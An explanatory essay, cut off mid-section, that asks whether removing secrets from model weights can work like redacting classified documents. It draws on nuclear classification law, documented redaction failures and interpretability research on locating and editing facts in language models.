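# Document redaction and the removal of knowledge from model weights: where the analogy breaks down

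## What is being compared, and why does it matter now?

Redaction is the removal of chosen passages from a document so that an agency can release the rest. Governments rely on it because secret and harmless material often sit in the same file. A reviewer cuts out the secret passages, someone checks the result, and the agency releases the document. US defense and nuclear agencies are now preparing to train AI models on secret records, which raises the question of whether an agency could remove the secrets from a trained neural network and release what is left. Computer scientists call this kind of removal machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it resembles one never trained on certain data. Whether unlearning can work for a model as redaction does for a document depends first on what the law counts as a secret and on what a trained model physically consists of.

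### Changing a document and changing a secret

Redaction is one part of sanitization, the process of making a document releasable. Sanitization also covers information not visible on the page, such as metadata (the author's name, editing dates) and earlier versions stored in the file. A digital document can still contain the redacted words underneath its black bars.

Officials can declassify information without handling any documents. The US Department of Energy has published a list of declassification decisions, *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions*, since 1994. Its foreword defines a declassification as a policy change that makes a specific classified fact or concept unclassified. One decision can affect many documents at once.

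The current US rules for nuclear secrets, in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, use "declassification" more loosely. There it means a determination either that information no longer needs protection or that "matter" (a document, computer file or other carrier) no longer contains or reveals classified information. Only the first is declassification in the strict sense. The second fits a well-sanitized memo, even though the line removed from it is still secret.

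Suppose an officer writes a memo in 1962 recording that Larch, a fictional depot, holds 40 warheads. Four other documents mention Larch. A staff history repeats the number in different words. A guard roster, a delivery schedule and a budget letter don't state it, but a patient reader could estimate it from them. Decades later, an agency trains a language model on all five documents and a great deal of other text.

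A reviewer redacts the memo by blacking out "40" and sanitizes it by also removing the earlier draft that the scanning software kept. If the government declassifies the number, neither step is necessary, and the agency has no reason to remove the number from the model either. Removal from a model is therefore a problem only for facts that the government still wants to keep secret, and in the nuclear field those facts can stay secret for a very long time.

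### Why nuclear secrecy follows the subject

Most US secrets are classified by an official who, acting under an executive order, decides that the information needs protection and marks it. Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate system based on statute. Its main category, Restricted Data, covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data the government has expressly declassified or moved to another category. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, new information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the Department of Energy's director of classification has ruled on it. Such information is commonly called "born classified", a phrase the encyclopedia article *Restricted Data* applies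 even to information that no government agency created.

The subject therefore matters much more than the paper or its author. The same title of the Code of Federal Regulations lets the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy rule that information is Restricted Data even if a private person in the United States developed it without a government contract. A leak does not automatically declassify information. People with access are not even allowed to confirm that a published guess is right, because confirming it can do more damage than the guess did.

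The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, a 1996 booklet for people who review old files, explains that Restricted Data also never becomes public automatically after a set number of years. The booklet's reason is that a weapon built to a 40-year-old design would be as great a threat in an adversary's hands as a modern one.

The Larch number would probably belong to a neighboring category with a misleading name, Formerly Restricted Data. This is information that the Departments of Energy and Defense have jointly moved out of Restricted Data because it relates mainly to the military use of weapons and ordinary safeguards are enough for it. It is still classified. The Department of Energy booklet lists storage locations and the allocation of weapons to theaters of war among the matters that usually fall into one category or the other. Under *Title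 42* of the U.S. Code, publishing data of this military kind takes a joint decision by the two departments, and the President decides if they disagree. (The statute still names the old Atomic Energy Commission, whose role here has passed to the Department of Energy.)

Real decisions of this sort can look arbitrary from outside. Unredacted's *Are the British More Open about Nuclear History than the U.S.?* (2015) describes how a joint committee of the two departments declassified the numbers of nuclear weapons aboard US Navy surface ships from 1953 to 1991, but denied a related request for another set of weapon numbers, also in the thousands. A historian would see two similar sets of figures, yet the second is still secret wherever it appears.

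"Wherever it occurs" is the hard part to apply to a trained model. The Larch number is secret in the memo, the staff history and a veteran's letter home, and it is also secret in the model if it is somewhere in there.

### What weights are, and how training changes them

A neural network is a very large formula. It multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, adds up the results, passes the sums through simple fixed functions, and repeats this through many layers. Training adjusts the multipliers, which are called weights. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each token that could come next.

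Training starts from random weights and corrects them in small steps. The software feeds in a passage and looks at the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next. The error, or loss, is *L* = −log *p*, which is near zero when the model gave the right token a high probability and large when it did not. The software then works out, for every weight *w*, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and moves it the other way:

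*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose the model reaches the words "Larch held" in the 1962 memo and gives "40" a probability of one in 1,000. The loss, using natural logarithms, is about 6.9. After one step, the probability might be one in 900 and the loss 6.8. That step changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the next passage, perhaps about truck maintenance, changes many of the same weights again.

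When training ends, the model file contains the final value of each weight but no copy of the memo. The model may still complete the sentence with "40". Researchers call it memorization when a model can reproduce whole passages of its training text closely or word for word.

These files are large but portable. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) gives about 130 gigabytes for one copy of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model with 70 billion weights. A copy that size fits on an ordinary portable drive. It works out to roughly two bytes per weight, although Carlson's slide labels the weights as 32-bit numbers, which would need twice the space.

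An agency with secret records would most likely fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, rather than start from random weights. Fine-tuning uses the same update rule as training from scratch, but it starts with a model that already handles English, physics and office prose.

The agency can then share the model through hosted access, where the operator keeps the weights and users send questions to a service, or it can release the weights for recipients to copy, run and alter. The document analogy is about released weights, since a reader who receives a redacted memo also keeps it.

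Models can also use secret documents without being trained on them. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes systems in which software searches a restricted library, passes the relevant text to a commercial model along with the user's question, and often erases both question and answer when the session ends. This doesn't change the model's weights. A newspaper report that a model is "on a classified network" may mean only this, in which case the weights contain nothing from the documents to unlearn.

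The legal definition of classified matter is awkward to apply to a model trained on secrets. It covers anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. On a plain reading, a weights file would qualify if the model produced the Larch number on request, mainly because the file would reveal the number, even if no engineer could point to where in the file it was. Whoever wants to release the file has to show that it neither contains nor reveals classified information.

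### What agencies have trained, and what they only plan

Commercial models are already routinely used on classified systems. In August 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear weapons laboratories, announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that had moved to a classified network. The machine's upcoming tasks included the study of plutonium aging (NNSA, 2025). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon was using commercial frontier models on both classified and unclassified systems. Neither source describes training models on classified data.

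In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon wanted to go further and have AI companies train versions of their models on classified information, for military use only. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the training would take place on copies of the models in a data center cleared for classified projects, and the department would remain the sole owner of the data. In rare cases, a company employee with the right clearance might see some of it. OpenAI and xAI were the likely suppliers.

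Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, objected that if the whole department uses one model, people within it could get information they aren't cleared to see, even if nothing reaches the public. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares data for such systems, gave German an example. An analyst working on Iraq should not be reading reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology, but a model trained on everything might give that analyst the sources' real names.

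Mehta's point extends the question of release beyond publication. An agency also releases a model when it passes the file from one compartment to another, to a contractor or to an ally. Each transfer gives the agency a reason to want a cleansed copy. The Pentagon plan would create transfers between compartments, even though no file would leave the government.

The Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore nuclear laboratories have a working prototype of something close to this, called Chandler after an Arizona city that stands for a midpoint between them. *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (Sandia Lab News, December 2025) describes the method, known as federated learning. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data, which never leaves the site. The software then exchanges the updated weights, averages them into a single model and sends that back for the next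 round. If the three sites return values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 for one weight, the shared value becomes 0.4.

Carlson, presenting the project for Sandia in August 2026, described the motive as "Want to share the model without sharing the data". People who cleanse a model hope for nearly the same thing, but averaging weights is not enough to achieve it. If Sandia had trained on the five Larch documents, their effect on its weights would have reached the other two laboratories, diluted to an unknown degree. The project's leaders seem aware of this. The laboratories signed a memorandum of understanding on data management and weight transfer before exchanging anything, and Sandia Lab News lists ensuring that the model "will not memorize or replicate the shared data" among the remaining research tasks.

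Chandler's training data appear to have been sensitive rather than secret. Carlson describes two sets. One held about two billion tokens of scientific papers posted publicly since January 2024, and the other held "actual data from three labs", including an initial share of about 150 million tokens from Sandia. He calls the Energy Department's data proprietary but never classified. The team could use the public papers to test a federated model against one trained in a single place. By August 2026, federated runs on those papers were complete for models with one billion and eight billion weights, and the run at 70 billion was still in progress.

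Training models on classified data is the stated goal, though. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's simulation office, told Sandia Lab News that the agency "is going to need" a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified datasets. In December 2025, NNSA (2025) asked companies and universities for proposals on classified AI development and preparing data for training. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud, built with Amazon Web Services, that was the first to receive enterprise authorization to process Secret/Restricted Data. It will house the agency's first workloads under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. Models could be trained on Restricted Data there, but NNSA did not name any in the announcement that had been.

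People close to the work say that joint training on classified data has not yet begun and that the groundwork for it is poor. Ian Lee, who works for a federal technology contractor, wrote up a 2026 panel of national laboratory staff in *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data*. Classified archives hold decades of records with inconsistent labels or none, and the laboratories have no common understanding of which information belongs at which classification level. The panel also had no answer to who would own a model trained on several laboratories' secrets, or what would happen to it if the partnership changed. A laboratory that left might well ask for its contribution to be removed from the shared weights, which would be a demand for unlearning before anyone had considered releasing the model publicly.

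None of these accounts reports a completed training run on classified material. That is only moderate evidence that no such run has happened, since an agency would have little reason to publicize one. If none has, rules for releasing such models can still be written before the models exist.

### Four assumptions behind the analogy

Anyone who proposes to remove knowledge from a model and then release it, as an archivist would redact and release the Larch memo, makes four assumptions. People rarely state them because they are natural for paper documents.

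1. **The secret has a location.** In the memo, "40" is on a particular line, and a reviewer can point to it. The matching claim about the model is that some identifiable set of weights carries the Larch number and not much else.
2. **Someone can delete it there.** Black ink removes the number and leaves the next sentence alone. Unlearning would have to remove the number from the model, as opposed to merely stopping the model from producing it, and leave the model's other abilities in working order.
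3. **A reviewer can confirm the deletion.** A second reader can go through the outgoing page line by line. Nobody can read 70 billion weights that way, so a reviewer has to put questions to the model, or run other tests on it, and infer from the results what remains.
4. **The released object stays as it was when the reviewer approved it.** A recipient can study the printed memo for years without its words changing. A recipient of released weights can train them further, and the approved model may not be the one that ends up in use.

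Paper does not always meet these four conditions either. The guard roster and the delivery schedule could still reveal the secret about Larch with every "40" blacked out, so even in documents a secret may not have a single location. One condition can also hold when another fails. An agency that trained a new model from scratch without the five documents would remove their influence without ever locating it. An operator that offers only hosted access can keep a model exactly as the reviewer left it, even if the reviewer was wrong about what it contained.

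## How does document redaction work, and how does it fail?

Before anyone cuts a word from the Larch memo, a reviewer has to decide which words are secret, mainly by using a classification guide. In *The Problem of Redaction*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) describes the older guides he has seen as basically lists of statements, each with a classification beside it. Some entries cover a single number and others a whole field of study.

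### From the guide to the released page

The reviewer checks whether each passage states a listed fact, implies it, or would let a reader derive it with help from another sentence. An entry on depot holdings plainly covers "Larch held 40 warheads". It less plainly covers a sentence that gives the depot's capacity and says the depot was half full. The reviewer also has to decide how much of the surrounding wording to remove, since even a leftover preposition can hint at whether the missing word was singular or plural.

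Wellerstein cites an argument by Peter Galison, another historian, that classification treats knowledge as separate pieces, when one piece usually leads to others. Wellerstein thinks this is truer of plutonium chemistry than of a simple count of components. By that standard, the Larch number is a fairly easy secret to cut out.

When agencies review old records, they sort whole file series before examining individual sentences. In the 1990s an executive order made large numbers of aging files subject to automatic declassification, and Congress then required safeguards against releasing nuclear secrets with them. Under the *Special Historical Records Review Plan (Supplement)* (2000), a series went through the agency's ordinary review if an official validated it as "highly unlikely" to contain Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data. If a series was likely to contain such data, someone who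 had passed a five-day Department of Energy course had to read it page by page. That person could flag a record for withholding but could not declassify nuclear information.

When the Department of Energy releases a document in part, two people review it. The cover of its *Twenty-Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2006), itself a "Deleted Version", has a stamp with separate lines for a first and a second reviewer. The stamp also lists the decisions they can make: keep the classification, cancel it, find no classified information, or bracket the classified passages.

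Reviewers sometimes made the cuts with a blade, and a 1947 record in the archives has neat holes where the numbers used to be. Today they mostly use software, which makes it easy to hide a passage without removing it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote a guide to this problem for people who turn Microsoft Word files into PDFs for release. The main rule in NSA's *Redacting with Confidence* (2005) is to delete secret text and never merely cover it, because a reader can almost always recover what a computer file only hides. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

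1. Save a copy of the document under a name that gives nothing away, and work on the copy.
2. Turn off the feature that records edits.
3. Delete every comment and every secret passage, chart and picture. If the gap spoils the layout, fill it with something meaningless, such as a row of Xs or a gray rectangle.
4. Read the whole document again, including headers, captions and footnotes.
5. Copy what is left into a new, blank document, so that the old file's editing history stays behind.
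6. Convert the new document to PDF with the options for carrying over metadata and comments switched off, and check the result.

The fifth step is needed because a Word file, unlike a paper page, has a history beyond what is visible. The NSA warns that this hidden part is often as sensitive as the text. One conversion option, off by default, even attaches the complete original document to the PDF.

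### Covered text that stays in the file

The NSA says the most common redaction mistake is covering text with black. In a PDF, the black rectangle and the words beneath it can be separate objects. If they are, someone who selects and copies the area gets the words without the rectangle.

Many published documents still contain the text they appear to redact. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, searched an archive of about ten million US federal court documents and found 710 in which the redacted text was still in the file, including 6,541 names. They also tested 11 popular redaction tools. Two drew a box over the text but left all of it in the file, so a clerk could have used either tool as intended and still published the redacted text.

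On December 19, 2025, the US Department of Justice released 4,085 PDF files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as a new law required. Within days, news outlets and social media accounts claimed that the department had made the same mistake and that readers could recover the blacked-out text. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, examined the release for the PDF Association, an industry body, and concluded that the department had redacted the files correctly. The software had overwritten the pixels inside the black boxes, so there was no text underneath to copy.

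The copy-and-paste failures were real, but they occurred in older documents. The news reports that Wyatt traced had used exhibits from earlier court cases, including a complaint against JPMorgan Chase. The department had previously published these exhibits with boxes that covered the text without removing it. The mix-up was easy to spot because every page of the new release has a serial number beginning with "EFTA", for the Epstein Files Transparency Act.

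Wyatt ran automated checks on all 4,085 files but looked closely at only a small random sample, and warns that there may be outliers. The finding is therefore better evidence about the department's method than about every file. The sampled files also contained a block of metadata, invisible in ordinary PDF viewers, that named the software the department had used. It survived because PDF software can save changes by adding them to the end of a file, leaving the earlier version underneath. This metadata was harmless, but the same mechanism could preserve an author's name or an earlier draft.

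Covering can fail on paper too. For a 1999 Los Alamos report, someone laid white paper over the secret passages and photocopied the pages, but the copier picked up the print underneath. Wellerstein (2021) recounts in *How not to redact a warhead* that a reader later made much of it legible by adjusting the contrast in photo-editing software.

### Traces around the cut

Proper deletion leaves a gap, and its width gives clues about the missing text. On most typewriters every character takes up the same space, so a reader of the 1962 memo could tell that the missing number has two digits. Modern fonts also usually give all digits the same width, but their letters vary in width, so a gap reveals more about a missing name than a missing number.

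Suppose the depots were all named after trees, and the reviewer had left the number and cut the depot's name. With the letter widths that Bland and colleagues list for Times New Roman, "Larch" is 4,776 units wide, "Cedar" 4,891, "Birch" 4,551 and "Maple" 5,232. In 12-point type, Larch and Cedar differ by about a quarter of a millimeter, but software can measure that easily, and only Larch fits the gap. If there were also a depot called Hazel (4,775 units), the width would be nearly useless for telling it from Larch.

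The paper's main discovery was that redacted text can leave a second trace, in shifts of the remaining characters that are too small to see. A PDF records where each character, or glyph, sits on the line, and in 12-point type it can record shifts of one six-thousandth of an inch. When Word saves a document as a PDF, it compares the character widths it used for its own layout with the widths in the font, keeps a running total of the difference, and shifts a character whenever the total gets too large. The shifts to the right of a name therefore depend partly on the letters in the name. Many redaction tools delete the name but leave every other character exactly where it was, which preserves the shifts.

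Bland and colleagues measured the leak in bits. If *N* names are equally likely beforehand and *n* of them fit the traces, the document has leaked log₂(*N*/*n*) bits, so each bit halves the list of possible names. They found that a typical Word document leaks about 13 bits about a deleted surname. That is enough to single out one name among about 8,000 (2¹³ = 8,192), which could be the staff of a large company.

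The figures come from a simulation that took sentences from *New York Times* articles, put candidate names one at a time into the same spot, and laid out each line as Word would. It then deleted the name and recorded the positions of the remaining text. Names that leave identical positions can't be told apart this way, but a name that leaves a unique pattern can be identified.

The hardest test used full names from the voter rolls of three states, where a reader starts with 19.6 bits of uncertainty. A Word file in 10-point Calibri leaked 15.9 of those bits. The best strategy, picking the most common name that fit, was right 38% of the time. The remaining 3.7 bits are equivalent to about 13 equally likely names, but the success rate was higher than one in 13 because some names are much more common than others. In Courier, where every letter has the same width, the leak was only 3.1 bits.

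Results on real documents were much weaker. The researchers found 769 vulnerable name redactions in two collections of government records and compared them with a dictionary of about seven million entries. Only three redactions matched exactly one entry. More than half matched none, and the rest typically matched hundreds. The paper says the method is better understood as ruling names out than as finding them. The method did better when the list of possibilities was short. In a third collection, five of nine redactions of things like countries and nationalities had exactly one match.

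The danger of the gap a redaction leaves depends heavily on what the reader already knows. A stranger would learn little from a gap in a memo, but a hostile intelligence service with a list of 30 possible informants might need only five bits of information to identify the right one.

There are fixes for most of this. A reviewer can cut the neighboring words as well, or round every gap to a standard width. Turning the page into an image reduces the leak but doesn't stop it. In one test, the leak fell from about 11 bits to about 8. Bland and colleagues consider the NSA's method the safest because the reviewer replaces the name before making the PDF, so Word calculates its nudges from the filler. But a reviewer who types one X per letter still reveals the length of the name. Some of the Epstein files have a milder form of this problem. Wyatt notes that their text is in Courier, so a reader can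 count the missing characters by looking at the lines above and below.

### Two copies with different cuts

A document can also leak when every copy is properly redacted. Government offices made carbon copies, so several agencies may each hold one. A historian can request the document from all of them, and each agency will give its copy to a different reviewer, who may be using a different edition of the guide and so may redact different passages.

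An agency sent Wellerstein two copies of a 1970 memo on how to write classification rules, in response to requests he made in 2008 and 2010. One reviewer had released the upper excerpt and deleted the lower, and the other had done the opposite, so the two copies together gave him the whole text. He told D'Agostino (2021), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he had done the same with two copies of a classification guide, and that reviewers mostly remove dull technical detail.

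Chuck Hansen, who spent years collecting records on US nuclear weapons, did this systematically. He stapled differently redacted copies of a document into small books, so that a reader could turn from one version of a page to the next. Some books had five or more versions of each page. He also used many separate releases to assemble a minimally redacted text of the physicist Hans Bethe's 1952 history of the hydrogen bomb program.

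The arithmetic favors the collector. Someone with several copies is missing only the passages that every reviewer cut. If three reviewers each have an even chance of cutting a borderline passage, and decide independently, all three will cut it only one time in eight. Each new release can reduce what is hidden and can never add to it. (This is different from compilation, where harmless items jointly reveal a secret that none of them contains. Hansen had the missing words in front of him. Comparing versions of a model raises a related problem.)

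Wellerstein thinks inconsistent redactions result from the design of the system, not from carelessness. Guides leave room for judgment, and two competent people will use it differently. Even the same office reverses its decisions. He cites a paragraph that reviewers cleared in 2001, withheld in 2003, cleared in 2007 and withheld again in 2012. An agency could avoid the problem by keeping a central record of every cut and copying it each time, but it would also repeat the first reviewer's mistakes.

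### What reviewers miss

The remaining kind of failure is the simplest. A reviewer reads a secret passage and lets it through.

Redaction software can't protect a name that nobody marks for deletion, even if it deletes marked text perfectly. The Epstein files provide an example of this too, in a later release of about three million pages. According to Michigan Public's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs while names in files* (2026), the Justice Department acknowledged leaving many victims' identities exposed. Some documents showed a victim's first name and others the last name. One woman described lists of 50 names on which the department had blacked out only one.

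Starting in 1999, Department of Energy staff looked for nuclear secrets (Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data) in records that other agencies or the National Archives had already declassified and opened to the public, and counted what they found. Most of these documents had been released whole, so the counts measure how well reviewers recognize a secret but provide little evidence of how well they redact one.

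Bad labeling often accompanied these errors and may often have caused them. In the Department of Energy's twelfth report, from August 2003, 470 of the 489 documents had incorrect or missing classification markings. So did 56 of 59 in the department's *Nineteenth Report* (2005) and 307 of 515 in its *Twenty-Fifth Report* (2007). But correct labels did not always help. The *Second Report* (1999) describes an agency that overlooked a document marked as Restricted Data, which the department took as a sign of a "systematic problem" with the review of that collection.

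The Larch memo would have been a typical find. *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the most common mistake was disclosing the locations of old weapons depots.

The table gives the counts from seven of the reports, including the *Fourth Report* (2001) and the Department of Energy's twenty-first, which dealt with microfilm. The last column is the number of classified pages divided by the number of pages examined.

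| Report | Pages re-examined | Classified pages found | Per million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, December 1999 | about 52,000,000 | about 40 | 0.8 |
| Fourth, August 2001 | about 28,000,000 | 60 | 2.1 |
| Twelfth, August 2003 | 1,281,000 | 574 | 448 |
| Nineteenth, November 2005 | 150,960 | 115 | 762 |
| Twenty-first, May 2006 | 2,591,400 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Twenty-second, August 2006 | 465,760 | 736 | 1,580 |
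| Twenty-fifth, May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 296 |

The highest rate is about 2,000 times the lowest, which suggests that these are not estimates of a single error rate. Rather than sampling pages at random, the department followed a review plan and re-examined file series that nobody had validated as "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets. The *Fourth Report* explains that the immediate aim was to find the series "most at risk". Suppose 1% of an archive's pages are in risky files, where one page in 600 is secret, and the other files contain no secrets. An inspector who opens only the risky files will report a rate of one in 600, but the rate for the whole archive is one in 60,000.

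The totals are less alarming. FAS's *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006) quotes William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group, who put the cost of re-reviewing 204 million pages at nearly $22 million, or about $3,300 for each page withdrawn. That implies roughly 6,700 withdrawn pages, or 33 per million. This rate is a minimum for the pages re-reviewed, since the second reviewers may have missed some secrets, and it excludes the series that officials had passed as safe.

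The department credits its training courses with reducing errors. In 2003 it found 45 wrongly declassified documents in 813,000 newly processed pages, compared with 489 in the 1,281,000 older pages covered by the same report. The new pages had about a seventh as many errors per page. In late 2005 it checked another 810,425 new pages and found none. But the old and new pages came from different collections, and some of the improvement may reflect less sensitive files.

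The harm from these errors is hard to assess. The documents in the *Second Report* had been open to the public for one to four years, and the department had no direct evidence that anyone had obtained and used the classified parts. Wellerstein knows of no case in which such an error helped a country build a weapon. Neither is strong evidence that the errors were harmless, since a foreign government that found something useful would keep quiet about it.

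### Why investigators can get to grips with these failures

Someone who discovers one of these failures can usually show it to others. Wyatt could name the exhibits with faulty boxes and explain the fault. Bland and colleagues could trace a leaked name to a particular calculation in Word, and they reported the two worst redaction tools to their makers. When victims told the Justice Department about nicknames and email addresses it had missed, its staff could search the rest of the files for them.

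An agency normally keeps the original document, so a second reviewer can also check the redacted version against it. Bland and colleagues tested their method in a similar way. They took court files in which the name was still under the box, deleted it properly, and tried to work out what it had been. Whenever the name was in their dictionary, their list of candidates included it. One list had 24 names and another had 210, so they could report both that the method worked and how far it fell short of an identification.

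A repair can remove much more than the secret, even when the secret's location is known. To withdraw the nine pages in the twenty-first report, the National Archives pulled one glass slide and seven reels of microfilm, each reel holding the equivalent of 2,100 pages. But the archivists knew which reels to pull because someone had viewed the film in a reader, seen the secret on a particular frame and written down where it was.

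## Is there a place in the weights where a secret is kept?

The equivalent of the archivists' note about the microfilm frame would be a list of the weights in a trained model that carry the Larch number and little else. Such a list is hard to make because a network normally uses the same weights for many facts. Researchers have become much better at working out what the parts of a network do, but none of the methods described here yields a complete list for a single fact.

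### Two facts in four weights

A toy memory with four weights can show the problem. Suppose that Cedar, a second fictional depot, held 35 warheads, and that the government has declassified that number. The memory recalls a depot's number by adding three of its weights, the first three for Larch and the last three for Cedar. If training starts with all four weights at zero and corrects them in small steps until both answers are right, the weights end at 10, 15, 15 and 5.

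Larch's number is then 10 + 15 + 15 = 40, and Cedar's is 15 + 15 + 5 = 35. Neither number appears among the weights. The table shows several attempts to remove the 40.

| Change to the memory | Weights | Answer for Larch | Answer for Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 15, 15, 5 | 40 | 35 |
| Set every weight that Larch uses to zero | 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Set only the first weight to zero | 0, 15, 15, 5 | 30 | 35 |
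| Set the first weight to −30 | −30, 15, 15, 5 | 0 | 35 |
| Make the smallest change that gives 0 and 35 | −14, 7, 7, 21 | 0 | 35 |

Zeroing all of Larch's weights is the closest equivalent to black ink, but it also ruins the answer for Cedar. Zeroing only the weight that Cedar doesn't use leaves three quarters of the Larch number. Setting that weight to −30 erases the Larch number without affecting Cedar, even though the weight supplied only 10 of the original 40. The smallest change that does this alters all four weights, including one that Larch never used. So even in this tiny memory, the best place to make a change isn't necessarily where the fact was stored.

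The clean edits are possible only because there are two facts and the editor knows both. Four weights can satisfy at most four independent sums exactly. Adding a fifth depot with its own combination of weights would usually make every answer slightly wrong, and a later change to one answer would alter the others. A language model has billions of weights, but it also has to store an enormous number of facts, and nobody has a list of every fact an edit should protect.

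The amount of overlap measurably affects removal in real models. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment that used the same data and the same three removal methods and varied only the model. With every method, models whose knowledge was more separate offered a better trade-off between forgetting the target and keeping the rest.

### Tracing a fact to a layer

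Language models process text in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its hidden state. A step called attention moves information between tokens. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately and adds its result to that token's hidden state.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing to find out which of these states matter when a model recalls a fact. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method has three steps:

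1. Run the model normally and save every hidden state.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state was carrying information the answer needed.

Meng and colleagues tried this on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs contributed 6.6 points at their peak, compared with 1.6 for attention. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject as soon as the model has read the subject's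 name.

They tested the idea by rewriting facts. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one block of an MLP's weights as a much larger version of the four-weight memory. The subject has a key *k*, a list of numbers that stands for it, and the weights *W* turn that key into a value, another list that carries facts about the subject. To attach a new value to the key, ROME computes

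*W*′ = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

Here *Λ* is proportional to the gap between the new value and the old one. *C*, estimated from Wikipedia, summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and steers the change away from them. The last row of the table changes the answer for Larch without disturbing Cedar in roughly this way. In a test with 10,000 statements, ROME's edits raised the model's accuracy on the edited statements from 22.2% to 99.8%.

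ROME overwrites a fact, so it is more like typing a false number over the "40" than blacking it out. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the mathematical form of the change can reveal the edited layer.

Still, tracing and editing together made a good case that facts have locations, because tracing pointed to the middle layers and edits there worked. But Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the tracing and editing results matched for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, then edited each fact at a range of layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and facts are best edited where they are stored, edits should work better at the layers where a fact's tracing effect is strong.

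Edits did not work better at the layers where causal tracing located a fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for the editing method ROME in the model tested, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored well outside the layers that editing methods normally target, but ROME could still change them.

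One reason to be careful with these percentages is that ROME's edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including the one closest to redaction, making the true answer as unlikely as possible. Across all of these, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

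They suggest this happens because information builds up from layer to layer, so a change at one layer can override what another supplies. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they write. The −30 in the toy memory works similarly.

I would not read this as proof that facts have no location.

The experiments used short English prompts and two fairly small models. They examined whole layers, and a method that examines smaller parts of the model might do better. Tracing also shows how information moves through the model on one particular sentence, rather than which weights put it there.

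Claims about where a model stores its knowledge are also hard to check, because nobody knows the true locations. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that scoring one location method against another only measures whether the two agree. Its solution is a test model whose makers choose which weights will store certain knowledge before they train it on the data.

Some newer evidence partly supports the idea of a location. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) describes attempts to remove knowledge of particular people from models that handle both images and text. Changing only the MLP layers that tracing ranked highest removed much of the target knowledge and kept most of the rest, while changing random layers caused the other knowledge to collapse. But tracing also pointed strongly to the attention parts of the model, and changing those barely affected what it remembered. Tracing was useful there in combination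 with other evidence, but would have been misleading on its own.

The kind of knowledge matters too. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) compared hazardous knowledge with toxic language. Earlier research had found a fairly structured mechanism for recalling facts, whereas the internal pattern that marks toxic text changed considerably from layer to layer. An objective designed for hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for one that acted on several layers. A single number like Larch's may therefore be one of the easier targets, while a way of reasoning that a model absorbed from thousands of weapons reports would probably be harder to locate.

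### Neurons that people can read

A layer is a coarse location, but its MLP has much smaller parts called neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from a token's hidden state. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the hidden state.

For years, many researchers thought that most neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be studied directly. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them as overlapping patterns. Researchers therefore often trained a second model to separate the patterns into cleaner units, called features.

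Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers need about as few ordinary MLP neurons as trained features to account for a behavior.

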